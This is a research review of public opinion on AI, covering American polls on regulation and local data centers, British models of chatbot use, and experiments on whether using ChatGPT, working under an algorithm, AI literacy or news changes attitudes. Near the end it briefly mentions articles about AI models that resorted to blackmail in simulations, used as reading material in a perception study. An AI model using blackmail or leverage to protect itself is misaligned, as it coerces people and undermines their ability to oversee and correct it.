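The regulation question is whether "the government" has done too little. Donald Trump led the federal government in 2026, so Democrats had a reason unrelated to AI to find fault with it. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done a better or worse job of regulating AI. Seventy-three percent of Democrats said better, and 68 percent of Republicans said worse.

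By a rough calculation, different expectations about AI explain only a small part of the party gap on regulation. In the spring, 83 percent of people who expected a very negative impact from AI said the government had done too little, compared with 43 percent of those who expected a very positive one. If these expectations were the only reason Democrats and Republicans differed, the gap between the parties would be less than five points, but it was 24. This estimate applies the national figures for each level of optimism to each party and leaves out people who weren't sure. Most of the gap must come from something else, and opinions of the government, or of regulation in general, are the obvious candidates.

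The same calculation for non-users and heavy users predicts a gap of about seven points, and the actual gap in the spring was seven. So users' better opinion of AI seems to affect their views on regulation. The effect is small because many people who like AI still want more rules for it.

Outside the United States, support for regulating AI doesn't always divide along political lines. *Understanding support for AI regulation* found little direct effect of ideology in Europe, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that neither ideology nor trust in government affected support. People who saw AI as a high risk and people who knew more about it were more supportive. Respondents in that survey rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" and didn't have to judge anyone's record, so some of the American party gap may come from the question used.

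The share of people expecting a negative effect on jobs is nearly identical for users and non-users, partly because it combines "somewhat negative" and "very negative" answers. Among non-users, 41 percent expected a very negative effect, compared with 26 percent of heavy users. That gap is wider than the one between Democrats (37 percent) and Republicans (26 percent). Privacy shows the same pattern, with 51 percent of non-users and 39 percent of heavy users answering "very negative." Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said that users' optimism "disappears" on privacy, jobs and data centers, but that is a little too strong for jobs and privacy, where heavy users are less likely than non-users to expect severe harm.

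Worry about losing one's own job to AI varies more by party than by personal use. In the spring survey, 48 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 46 percent of non-users and 42 percent of heavy users. These figures exclude people who weren't working. The party gap may reflect occupation rather than loyalty, since Democrats may hold more of the office jobs that AI threatens, but the survey's published figures don't separate occupations.

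### The turn against data centers

Few people have direct experience of data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8 percent of data center opponents live near one. A Caltech survey found high but not overwhelming support for a ban in states with many data centers, such as Virginia, Texas and Ohio, and overwhelming support in Maine and Vermont.

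Opposition to data centers is also recent. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* found that 14 percent of voters nationally opposed building them in March 2025, 42 percent that December and 53 percent in April 2026. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, an early poll on local construction, found 36 percent in favor, 32 percent against and 32 percent unsure. By September 2026, 65 percent opposed a local data center and 11 percent supported one, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026).

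Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71 percent opposed a local data center. The Annenberg survey had just found 49 percent opposed, but 30 percent of its respondents gave a neutral answer, whereas almost nobody in Gallup's results falls in the middle. Gallup's comparison with a local nuclear power plant, which only 53 percent opposed in the same survey, is more informative than either figure.

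Polls differ on whether opposition to data centers rose equally in both parties. In a series of polls for POLITICO, respondents said whether they would oppose a data center within three miles of home. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, opposition rose from 33 percent in January 2026 to 53 percent in July among Harris voters, but only from 26 to 33 percent among Trump voters. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, described attitudes as increasingly polarized. The Annenberg survey, over a slightly shorter period, found a rise of 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so the party gap did not widen. Its random sample and repeated interviews make it more reliable for those months, though much of the polarization could have happened in January and early February, before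 its first round began.

Either way, Republicans became more opposed while a Republican president was promoting data centers. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) describes Trump's support for them as "full-throated", yet in the UMass survey even the strongest supporters of his MAGA movement opposed a local data center by 42 to 25 percent. Party affects how strongly people object, but the president's endorsement has not been enough to make his own supporters want one nearby.

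Between the two Annenberg rounds, opposition to data centers rose by 11 points among people who did not use AI and by 12 among both light and heavy users. How much people used AI in the spring did not predict whether they would oppose data centers in the summer.

This complicates a popular explanation for opposition to data centers, that people see them as representing AI. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) summarizes an experiment that compared data centers with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants. It concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but treat a proposed data center as a question about the whole AI industry. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* quotes the pollster Seb Wride making a similar point. If this fully explained the opposition, heavy users, who are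 far more positive about AI's impact, should mind data centers less, and opposition shouldn't have jumped while views of AI's impact stayed flat. The explanation could still hold if people are judging the companies rather than the technology, since a satisfied chatbot user may distrust the company behind it.

In Gallup's survey, opposition to a local data center was much more strongly associated with worry about the environment than with worry about energy, which is closer to a household's own interests. Among people worried about the quality of the environment, 78 percent were opposed, compared with 52 percent of those who weren't. Among people worried about the availability and cost of energy, 73 percent were opposed, compared with 65 percent of those who weren't.

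### How settled these opinions are

The Annenberg Public Policy Center compared the spring and summer answers of the 1,241 people who took both surveys. Among them, opposition to local data centers rose by 12.5 points, plus or minus about 3.5. This is the share who became opponents minus the share who stopped being opponents, so if anyone stopped, more than 12.5 percent changed their answer. Support fell by 7.1 points, and the other 5 points or so of the growth in opposition came from the neutral group.

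Among these people, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points over the same four months, and the share wanting more regulation rose by 3.4 points. Neither change was statistically significant.

The correlations between the two rounds show how consistent individual answers were. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's first answers perfectly predicted their second, and 0 would mean that they didn't help predict them. The correlation was 0.64 for expected impact and 0.55 for data centers, so first answers account for about 41 percent and 30 percent of the variation in second answers (the squares of the correlations). People are never perfectly consistent in surveys. The correlation for how often they used AI was only 0.66, so their opinions of AI's impact were about as stable as their reports of their own use.

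Opinions on data centers were still forming and were less stable, with a correlation of 0.55 between people's earlier and later answers. The general rise in opposition doesn't by itself explain that figure, because the correlation would still have been 1 if everyone had moved one step toward opposition. People also changed places relative to each other, with some turning sharply against data centers while others stayed put or softened.

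The comparison makes opinions about expected impact look slightly more stable than they are. The correlation for that question is based on 1,089 people and excludes those who weren't sure, who presumably had the least settled views. It would also take at least three interviews, rather than two, to distinguish a real change of mind from a careless answer.

Neither worldview nor use explains the jump in opposition very well. Worldviews rarely change in four months, and opposition rose equally at every level of use. News coverage, local disputes and election campaigns could all have changed in that time.

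### Use and politics in one British model

The American table compares use and party side by side, whereas Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, put use and politics into a single regression, so each estimate holds the other constant. They surveyed 2,002 British adults online in December 2025, asking specifically about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their study is therefore a cleaner test for generative AI.

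Respondents placed themselves on a slider from 0, meaning that chatbots will create more harms than benefits, to 100, meaning more benefits than harms. The average was 56.7. A second slider recorded politics, from 0 for extremely left to 100 for extremely right. The model predicts the first score from five traits:

score = constant + 18.90 × (regular user) + 1.07 × (politics ÷ 10) + 7.35 × (male) + 1.65 × (age ÷ 10) + 0.18 × (has a degree)

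The model predicts that a regular user, meaning someone who uses a chatbot at least weekly, will score about 19 points higher than a less frequent user of the same age, gender, education and politics. Moving from moderate left (25 on the political scale) to moderate right (75) adds about 5 points, and moving from extreme left to extreme right adds less than 11. Gender makes more difference than the move from moderate left to moderate right, while education makes almost none.

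Politics matters more when the question is about worry. Regular use multiplied the odds of being worried about chatbots' risks (the number who are worried divided by the number who aren't) by 0.35. Each 10 points to the right on the political scale multiplied them by 0.92, or about 0.43 across the whole scale. Few people are at the extremes, but the gap between the effects of politics and use is still much smaller than it is for the overall score.

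The sample probably exaggerates the role of personal use somewhat. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in studies, and 93 percent of their respondents had tried a chatbot. The national figure was 58 percent in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which they cite. Prolific users who still avoid chatbots may object to them more strongly than the average non-user does. The model also can't show whether using chatbots improves people's opinions of AI or whether people who already have favorable opinions become users.

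The model also covers only the kind of question on which use matters more than party in the United States. It does not cover regulation, jobs or data centers, so British politics could divide people on those subjects without affecting these results. The five traits together account for 16 percent of the variation in scores, which leaves most of the disagreement about chatbots unexplained. A left-right slider is also a limited measure of worldview, because two people who both choose 50 are politically identical in the model but may disagree completely about tradition, authority and science.

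## Whether using a chatbot changes a person's opinion

Regular chatbot users in Britain rated chatbots about 19 points higher than other people did. Part of that gap is probably the effect of use, and part is probably selection, the tendency of people who already think well of chatbots to take them up. A survey taken at one moment can't show how much each contributes:

observed gap = effect of use + selection

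The gap in average opinion between users and non-users is the sum of two parts. The effect of use is the users' average opinion minus what their average would have been if they had never used a chatbot. Selection is that hypothetical average minus the non-users' average. The hypothetical average cancels out when the two parts are added, so a pollster can measure the gap without knowing either part.

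Here is an example with invented numbers. A country has 1,000 people. Half are enthusiasts, who would rate chatbots 70 out of 100 before trying one, and half are skeptics, who would rate them 40. Then 400 of the enthusiasts and 100 of the skeptics start using chatbots, and using them changes nobody's rating.

| Invented example | Enthusiasts (score 70) | Skeptics (score 40) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
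| Users | 400 | 100 | 64 |
| Non-users | 100 | 400 | 46 |

The 18-point gap between users and non-users is entirely due to selection. If using a chatbot had also raised every user's score by 5 points, users would average 69 and the gap would be 23 points, with 5 from use and 18 from selection. A pollster who found a 23-point gap could not distinguish this case from one in which use contributed 15 points and selection 8.

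Selection can also make opinions seem to change when they haven't. Suppose employers now require 200 more of the skeptics to use a chatbot, and using it still changes nobody's mind. The average falls from 64 to 57 among users and rises from 46 to 50 among non-users, so the gap shrinks to 7 points. Users would appear to be becoming less favorable toward the technology.

Holding other traits constant only partly removes the differences between people who choose to use chatbots and those who don't. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) controls for such traits in an American survey by Pew, but still treats the link between use and attitudes as non-causal, because earlier attitudes could have led people to adopt the tools.

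There is good evidence that chatbot users differ from non-users in ways that could affect their opinions. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a probability panel of 12,224 Americans, conducted in two rounds over a year. Men, younger adults, graduates, people with higher incomes and people in analytical jobs were more likely to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Use was also more common among people who scored above the median on cognitive ability, internet literacy and openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity about new things. Many of these differences widened during the year.

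Curious people who are at ease online would probably think better of chatbots even if they had never used one. But Angrisani and colleagues also found more use among people who lean Democratic, and Democrats are the more critical party on most questions about AI. This part of selection lowers users' average opinion, so it would hide some of any improvement that comes from use.

Random assignment avoids these problems. If the 500 users in the invented country were chosen at random, each group would contain about 250 enthusiasts and 250 skeptics and would average about 55 before anyone used a chatbot.

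### Half an hour of useful help

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then did the same three tasks in an online survey that took about 28 minutes. They improved a harsh, badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, judged the persuasiveness of two opposing texts about a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage adapted from a law school admission test. The best tenth of each group earned a bonus.

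ChatGPT helped people with the tasks, so the experiment shows what happens to people's opinions when a chatbot works well for them. A companion paper, *No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023), used GPT-4 to grade the answers on a five-point scale. Encouragement to use ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.8 points for the email, 0.4 for the judgment of the texts and 1.4 for the difficult passage, and people finished all three tasks faster. GPT-4 might favor prose from a related system, but its grades matched human grades about as well as human grades matched each other.

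After the tasks, everyone answered questions about AI, their jobs, social policy and their politics. The last column gives the 95 percent margin of error for each effect.

| Question | Group told not to use ChatGPT | Effect of encouragement | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% agree | +8.8 points | ±5.7 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% agree | +7.5 points | ±6.1 |
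| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% agree | −8.3 points | ±5.9 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% agree | −10.2 points | ±6.1 |
| Technology will replace my job within five years | 19.1% likely | −2.7 points | ±4.7 |
| I will lose my job through weaker technological skills | 9.2% likely | +0.2 points | ±3.5 |
| Government should ensure training for all who want it (5-point scale) | 4.13 | +0.21 | ±0.12 |
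| Government should ensure a job for all who want one (5-point scale) | 3.82 | +0.14 | ±0.15 |
| Government should ensure a decent living for the unemployed (5-point scale) | 4.03 | +0.13 | ±0.14 |
| Own politics, from 0 (left) to 10 (right) | 4.56 | −0.33 | ±0.26 |

All four general attitudes toward AI became more favorable. The share of people who called AI a serious threat to humanity fell by about a fifth, a large drop for half an hour of office work. Fear of being replaced by technology did not rise, and the margin of error allows for an increase of at most about 2 points.

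These are the effects of encouraging people to use ChatGPT, and some participants may have ignored their instructions. If so, actually using ChatGPT probably had a somewhat larger effect.

The shift on social policy is harder to explain. Before collecting the data, Haslberger and colleagues predicted that using ChatGPT would make people fear for their jobs, dislike AI more and therefore want more protection from the state. Only the predicted rise in support for protection appeared, and only the effect on support for training was clearly larger than its margin of error. They later suggested that the cause was sociotropic concern, which is concern for society rather than oneself. On this view, people who found ChatGPT useful expected to gain from it but thought other workers might lose.

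That is plausible, but the experiment did not directly measure concern for others, and one result suggests otherwise. At the end of the survey, people wrote in their own words what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labor market. Those encouraged to use ChatGPT wrote slightly less about retraining and income support for displaced workers, and slightly more about the limits of current AI. People newly worried about other workers would presumably have written more about helping them. Alternatively, ChatGPT's assessment of the texts about basic income in the second task might have directly affected people's views on welfare. Both groups read the texts, but only one could also read the assessment.

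The move to the left deserves even less weight. It was only a third of a point on an eleven-point scale, and people placed themselves on that scale just after answering the questions about social policy. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that some people who had just supported left-wing policies may have described themselves as more left-wing to be consistent. In the abstract of the journal version of *Rage against the machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) report stronger support for "activating" policies, such as retraining, but don't mention a move to the left.

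Support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points among men and fell by about the same amount among women. Attitudes toward AI improved in both groups, but the belief that AI products do more good than harm rose by 10 points among men and only 1 point among women. The sample included too few women to be confident that this last difference was real.

Random assignment made the two groups similar, but the sample didn't represent the country because everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account. To find them, the polling company YouGov had questioned 34,211 people that spring, of whom only 5,350 had an account. Two-thirds of the final sample were men and almost four-fifths had degrees. Haslberger and colleagues think using account holders makes their estimates conservative, because complete beginners might be more impressed. But the estimates could also be too high, since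 people who sign up early for a new technology may be easier to please than those who avoid it. Only 30 percent of the sample used ChatGPT weekly and 23 percent never used it, and leaving out the frequent users gave similar results.

### Use with no practical purpose

In a laboratory experiment, using ChatGPT increased people's acceptance of AI, and the increase depended heavily on how they used it. *Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025) compared groups that used an unaltered version of ChatGPT in different ways over three semi-structured 20-minute sessions. Guided exploration with no practical goal was especially effective. This suggests that practical use does not improve opinions the most, although it should if people judge a chatbot by how useful it is.

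That kind of use also encouraged solutionism, the belief that technology can solve all the world's major problems. Flaßhoff and colleagues warn that some ways of using AI can foster uncritical beliefs about what it will be able to do. Some of the change in opinion may therefore come from wonder rather than a fair assessment of the tool. For example, someone who spends an hour asking ChatGPT about the future may come away more impressed, but knowing less about where it fails, than someone who spends an hour using it to fix a spreadsheet.

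Using AI doesn't always have a clear effect on people's opinions of it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned AI tools to people taking part in online discussions and compared their views of AI before and after. On one of the questions, none of the four tools changed answers by a statistically significant amount. A tool that offered suggestions came closest (p = .07), but with four tools and several questions, a result like that could easily arise by chance.

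### Working for an algorithm

People also encounter AI when it makes decisions about them. In February 2023, researchers began a field experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, to test whether working under an algorithm changes people's opinions of algorithms in government. The experiment used a hiring algorithm rather than generative AI, so the results concern attitudes toward AI in general.

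The researchers invited 2,375 American workers, of whom 1,502 completed the last of three rounds. The first round was a survey. Among many unrelated questions, the researchers asked whether workers would support using a predictive algorithm instead of a human for public decisions such as where to send police patrols, who should get parole and how to allocate food stamps. They then described two further jobs. One paid $1 for sorting short texts. The other, which almost anyone would prefer, paid $3 for rating comments and supposedly suited people who were good at seeing the bigger picture.

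Three days later, the workers learned which job they had got. Some were told that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a named member of the hiring team had. In fact, the jobs were assigned at random, and everyone did the same task of reading eight expert comments and rating their tone. Some workers read mostly positive comments about AI, some read mostly negative ones, and the rest read comments about fashion. Four to seven days after that, what appeared to be a different employer invited them to take a seemingly unrelated survey, which repeated the questions about algorithms in government.

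Being managed by an algorithm made no detectable difference to those answers. The estimated effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on a standardized index of eight questions, and none was statistically significant. This was true whether the algorithm had given workers the job they wanted or turned them down.

Most workers assigned by the algorithm noticed this and evidently disliked it, but they didn't conclude that the government should avoid algorithms. At the end, 73 percent of them correctly remembered that an algorithm had assigned them, and some of those it turned down complained that an algorithm couldn't know how well they would perform. Workers assigned by the algorithm were also less satisfied and put in less effort than those assigned by a person, and there was weaker evidence that they made more mistakes.

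Reading about AI did change the workers' views. Reading mostly positive comments raised support for algorithms in government by about 0.04 on the index, and the effect was still there days later. This average effect is small, but support changed much more on some questions. Support for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction was 12 points higher among workers who had read positive comments, and 8 points lower among those who had read negative ones, than among those who had read no comments about AI. Views on parole and restraining orders, where support for AI was lowest to begin with, hardly changed.

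Prior opinion did not prevent this effect. Workers who began as skeptics became more favorable after reading positive comments, and workers who began favorable became less so after reading negative ones. In the nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, people with opposing values disagreed more after reading the same text. One reason may be that Kahan's team gave equal space to risks and benefits, so readers could accept the points that suited them, whereas seven of the eight comments here took the same side.

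This tests the role of prior opinion about AI, but only indirectly the role of politics. Democrats and Republicans in the experiment started with no significant difference in their views on AI in government, so there was little partisan disagreement for the information to strengthen or weaken. The British experiment can't isolate the role of politics either, because it measured political orientation only after people had done the tasks. It is still unknown whether conservatives and progressives respond differently to the same month of using a chatbot.

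### Why a chatbot changed minds and an algorithmic boss did not

The difference may depend more on what people learned about AI than on whether their experience was pleasant. Workers who got the better-paid job from the algorithm had a pleasant experience too, but it didn't make them any keener on AI in government. Someone who watches ChatGPT repair an angry email learns something about what AI can do, whereas the workers learned only that an algorithm had approved or rejected them and couldn't judge whether its decision was a good one.

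The American workers were also asked about things further from their experience. The British participants used AI and then answered questions about AI in general and whether people like them would benefit. The American workers experienced a decision about a $3 job and were then asked about decisions on parole and food stamps. There is no particular reason why being turned down for the job should settle their views on those. Support for government limits on AI fell by 8 points in Britain, so the distinction isn't simply between general attitudes and policy views. Perhaps people apply their experience to policy when the policy concerns something like the tool they have just used.

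The studies also differed in timing. The British participants answered within minutes, while the American workers answered days later, when an effect could have faded. But the researchers also asked the American workers about algorithms in government straight after the task and found no effect of the algorithmic boss then either, so timing explains less of the difference in results than it seems to. Because the British participants answered so soon, their answers don't show how long the effect lasted. A good impression of ChatGPT might last for years, or only until it next gets a fact wrong.

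The British participants could also see what the study was about, and after half an hour of using ChatGPT at a researcher's request, they may have given slightly kinder answers about AI out of politeness. The field experiment guarded against this by hiding the link between the job and the final survey. Because politeness may have inflated the 8-to-10-point improvements in Britain, they are probably best read as an upper estimate of how much one useful session changes opinion, though months of use could change it more.

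These effects are still large enough to matter. In the American survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the shares of heavy users and non-users who expected AI to harm the country differed by 12 to 25 points. The British effect was measured in a different country and on a different question, so it can't be subtracted from the American gap, but selection is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

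### Following people for a year

To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers would ideally interview people before they first use a chatbot and again some months later, and compare them with people who never start. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that new users go from 60 to 64 on the scale while people who never start go from 45 to 43. The 15-point difference at the start is selection. New users rose by 4 points while the others fell by 2, so the estimated effect of use is 6 points. This estimate is correct only if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without chatbot use.

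Few studies resemble this design. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, who surveyed a panel of Americans in six rounds between September 2024 and July 2025, say there is little data linking AI use to psychological measures over time. Their own panel mostly shows what happens after people have started using AI. Ehrhardt explains in *From Creepiness to Delegation* that the panel tracked each participant's opinion of their "favorite" AI system, which suggests that most of them already had one.

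In that panel, people's intention to use AI started high and declined over the six rounds, with a small recovery, Luther and Sarigül found in *From Tools to Companions?*. People increasingly saw AI as a tool, although the researchers had expected them to increasingly see it as a social partner. The size of the decline is uncertain because the panel shrank from 1,007 people to 434, according to Ehrhardt. If people who lost interest in AI were more likely to leave the panel, the real decline was steeper.

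People's feelings can also fade while they come to rely on chatbots more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed the same 114 people through three rounds over more than a year.

| Average score | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitudes toward AI | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes toward AI | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

Between the second and third rounds, people reported becoming more dependent on AI, yet positive and negative attitudes both fell. Only 30 percent became more positive and only 18 percent more negative. The balance between positive and negative feelings hardly changed, which looks more like people getting used to AI than being won over or turning against it. The group was small, at 114 people, and without a comparison group nobody can say how much of the change came from using AI and how much from other events that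 year.

Workplace trials give researchers a better chance to survey people before they start using a chatbot. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed staff at an American state transportation department before and after an eight-week trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. After training and hands-on use, staff adjusted their expectations of Copilot, and their views of its usefulness, ease of use and trustworthiness changed. But because the training and use came together, the study can't separate the effect of using Copilot from the effect of what the trainers said about it. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether the new opinions last, and the researchers recommend another survey after six or twelve months.

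### What has changed since 2023

The two largest experiments took place within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Only 15 percent of the American workers were familiar with it, and 82 percent of the people YouGov screened in Britain had never used it. Much of what participants learned is now common knowledge. A person who has used chatbots for three years is unlikely to be as impressed by a well-edited email, so repeating the British experiment with the same tasks would probably produce a smaller effect. Many people who still avoid chatbots have presumably had the chance to try one and decided against it, so they might not respond like the account holders of 2023 either.

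The finding about jobs looks the least secure. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), a summary of the British experiment, includes the researchers' warning that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. More recent American data fit that warning. The average worker put the chance of losing their job to AI within two years at one in five, while workers who used generative AI on the job put it at one in four. Using AI at work may have made them more worried. But generative AI is also most common in the jobs it seems most able to do, so people in those jobs might have been just as worried without using it.

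## What knowledge and new information do to opinion

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's knowledge of AI and found that those who knew less were usually keener to use it. Of 301 people they asked online, 64 percent expected the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more, and only 17 percent thought they would want to use it less. The finding also conflicts with the common assumption that the public opposes AI because it doesn't understand it, which implies that teaching people about AI should win many of them over. *Latent profiles of college students' AI literacy* gives the usual reasoning for this assumption, that people who don't know how AI works feel uncertain about it, and over time the uncertainty turns into distrust and resistance.

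### Feeling informed and being informed

Researchers call knowledge of AI "AI literacy", but they measure it in different ways. According to Tully and colleagues, most earlier measures assessed how much people believed they knew. *Turkish adaptation of the Artificial Intelligence Self-Efficacy Scale (AISES)* describes a common questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "I can distinguish between intelligent devices and non-intelligent devices". Confident people may agree even if they can't do this, which is less of a problem with a test that has right and wrong answers.

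New information differs from both because it reaches a person at a particular moment and researchers can randomly choose who gets it. It can even make people feel less informed. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave some Americans a paragraph about AI's effects on the environment. Those readers then rated themselves 4 to 5 points less informed, on a 100-point scale, than people who had read nothing.

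Several studies link AI literacy to favorable attitudes. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reports a correlation of 0.285 between literacy and attitudes among 1,482 students, so literacy accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in attitudes. Literacy was more strongly correlated with anxiety (−0.434) and most strongly with the students' belief in their own ability to use AI (0.509), as one would expect if literacy scores partly measure confidence. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, a study of trainee teachers, found that higher literacy was linked directly to more positive attitudes, but to fewer negative attitudes only through lower anxiety.

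Selection may explain part of these correlations, and *The structural pathways from AI attitude to AI literacy among university students* models attitude as leading to literacy.

One experiment, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), tried to raise AI literacy. In it, 141 people took a lesson in which they played the part of a language model in training, while 133 people in a comparison group did a different activity. The lesson group reported higher literacy afterward (55.2 against 51.4). But trust in AI fell in both groups, by 0.43 points after the lesson and 0.37 points in the comparison group. Both activities discussed AI's limitations, which may explain the fall. Trust isn't the same as a general attitude toward AI, but the result gives little support to the idea that lessons will make people view AI more favorably.

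Knowledge may make people more discriminating about AI. The review *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites a survey in several countries in which teachers who understood AI better saw both more benefits and more reasons for concern. It also cites a study in which general digital literacy raised trust in medical AI while AI literacy lowered it. If learning about AI gives people more reasons both to favor it and to worry about it, their overall opinion won't necessarily improve.

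### Why people who know less may want AI more

Tully and colleagues ran six studies with individuals and one comparing countries. In the fourth, 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test about AI. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would prefer a human or an AI system to do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe, planning a date or coming up with a funny story. Preference for AI was 0.10 points lower for each additional correct answer, or about one point lower for ten more correct answers.

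The proposed explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. They may assume that writing a funny story takes a sense of humor, so they are awed by a machine that writes one and want to use it. People who know that the machine works from patterns in data can see how it might write one without a sense of humor, and they are less impressed.

The best evidence for this comes from the last study, in which some people judged tasks that seem to need human traits and others judged tasks that don't. Each extra correct answer lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points for the first kind of task and raised it by 0.08 for the second. So knowledge doesn't make people less favorable to AI in general, which fits the idea that it makes certain uses seem less magical. But this probably isn't the only reason, because in the study of 1,006 Americans, ratings of how magical AI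 seems accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10-point difference.

Separating willingness to use AI from opinion of it resolves much of the apparent conflict with the findings on nursing students. In the fifth study, 1,000 people took a 17-question test. Low scorers were more willing to adopt AI than high scorers, but they were also more afraid of what it would do to humanity and thought it less capable. The lower fear among high scorers is consistent with the lower anxiety among nursing students who knew more.

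Some conflict remains, because the readiness score in that study included a question about attitude, namely whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. But the differences were small. A fairly high scorer and a fairly low one (one standard deviation above and below the average) would differ by about 0.2 points on readiness and 0.4 on fear, both on seven-point scales.

The link may also be weak for chatbots. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyzes the third study, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. People whose literacy was one standard deviation higher had about a third lower odds of having tried the four kinds other than writing assistants (image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps). For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were only 6 percent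 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the controls Tully and colleagues originally used, people with higher literacy used writing assistants significantly less often, so the link may be weak rather than absent.

Careless answers might explain part of this pattern. For each of the four less common tools, between 65 and 78 percent of people had never used it, so anyone clicking at random would seem to use these tools more than most people do, and would also do badly on the test. Carelessness can't be the full explanation, because the link remained after controlling for general knowledge, on which careless people would also score badly. But in the much larger American panel that Angrisani and colleagues studied, people with more internet literacy were more likely to use language models, so it would be a mistake to conclude that chatbot users generally know the least.

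### Good and bad news about the environment

Experiments that give people information at random avoid the problem that those who choose to learn about AI may already differ from those who don't. Brodeur and colleagues randomly divided 2,142 Americans, recruited through Prolific, into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, or by 40 percent combined with other policies. Two others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. The fifth group read nothing. Within each pair, one text cited a scientist and the other a news article, but the source made almost no difference.

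In the table, every scale runs from −100 to 100, and the figures in brackets are 95 percent margins of error.

| Question | Average with no message | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 (±6.2) | −29.4 (±6.4) |
| AI's impact on humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 (±6.3) | −10.5 (±6.4) |
| AI's impact on my life | 36.8 | +3.3 (±5.1) | −5.7 (±5.2) |
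| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 (±5.6) | +5.4 (±5.5) |
| Subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 (±5.7) | −6.3 (±5.8) |
| Preference for an AI thermostat | −19.6 | +11.2 (±7.6) | +2.3 (±7.6) |
| Expected increase in own chatbot use | 25.9 | −0.6 (±3.7) | −9.3 (±3.8) |

The messages changed beliefs far more than they changed views on regulation. Bad news moved beliefs about the environment by 29 points but support for stricter rules by only about 5. Brodeur and colleagues count the effect on rules as significant because they tested only for a change in the direction they had predicted. The effect just misses significance on the usual two-sided test. Support for subsidies moved more, probably because the good news was about energy savings in buildings, which the subsidies would fund.

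Bad news also lowered opinions of AI's effect on humanity, while good news had no clear effect on them. That might mean people give more weight to harm, but the two texts also covered different subjects. The bad news was about AI technologies "such as ChatGPT", while the good news was mostly about buildings. Someone could believe the good news about efficient heating and still see no reason to change their opinion of AI's effect on humanity.

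People said they would use chatbots less, but nobody checked whether they did. They answered right after reading, so the effects may have faded within a day. Brodeur and colleagues report no results by political outlook, and they left their planned comparisons by chatbot use and trust for later work.

### Alarming articles

Longer and more frightening texts don't necessarily change more opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues questioned 815 American adults before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Most read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, some of which were worded to make the systems sound human. This wording made little or no difference on 12 of the 13 measures, and the result for the other was unclear.

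Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including one on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and one on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. This ratio, called the Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size, so it can be very large even when the change is small. For views on whether AI would replace human workers, the data fit no change about seven times better than a change. The result for views on humans losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising because that was a main theme of the articles.

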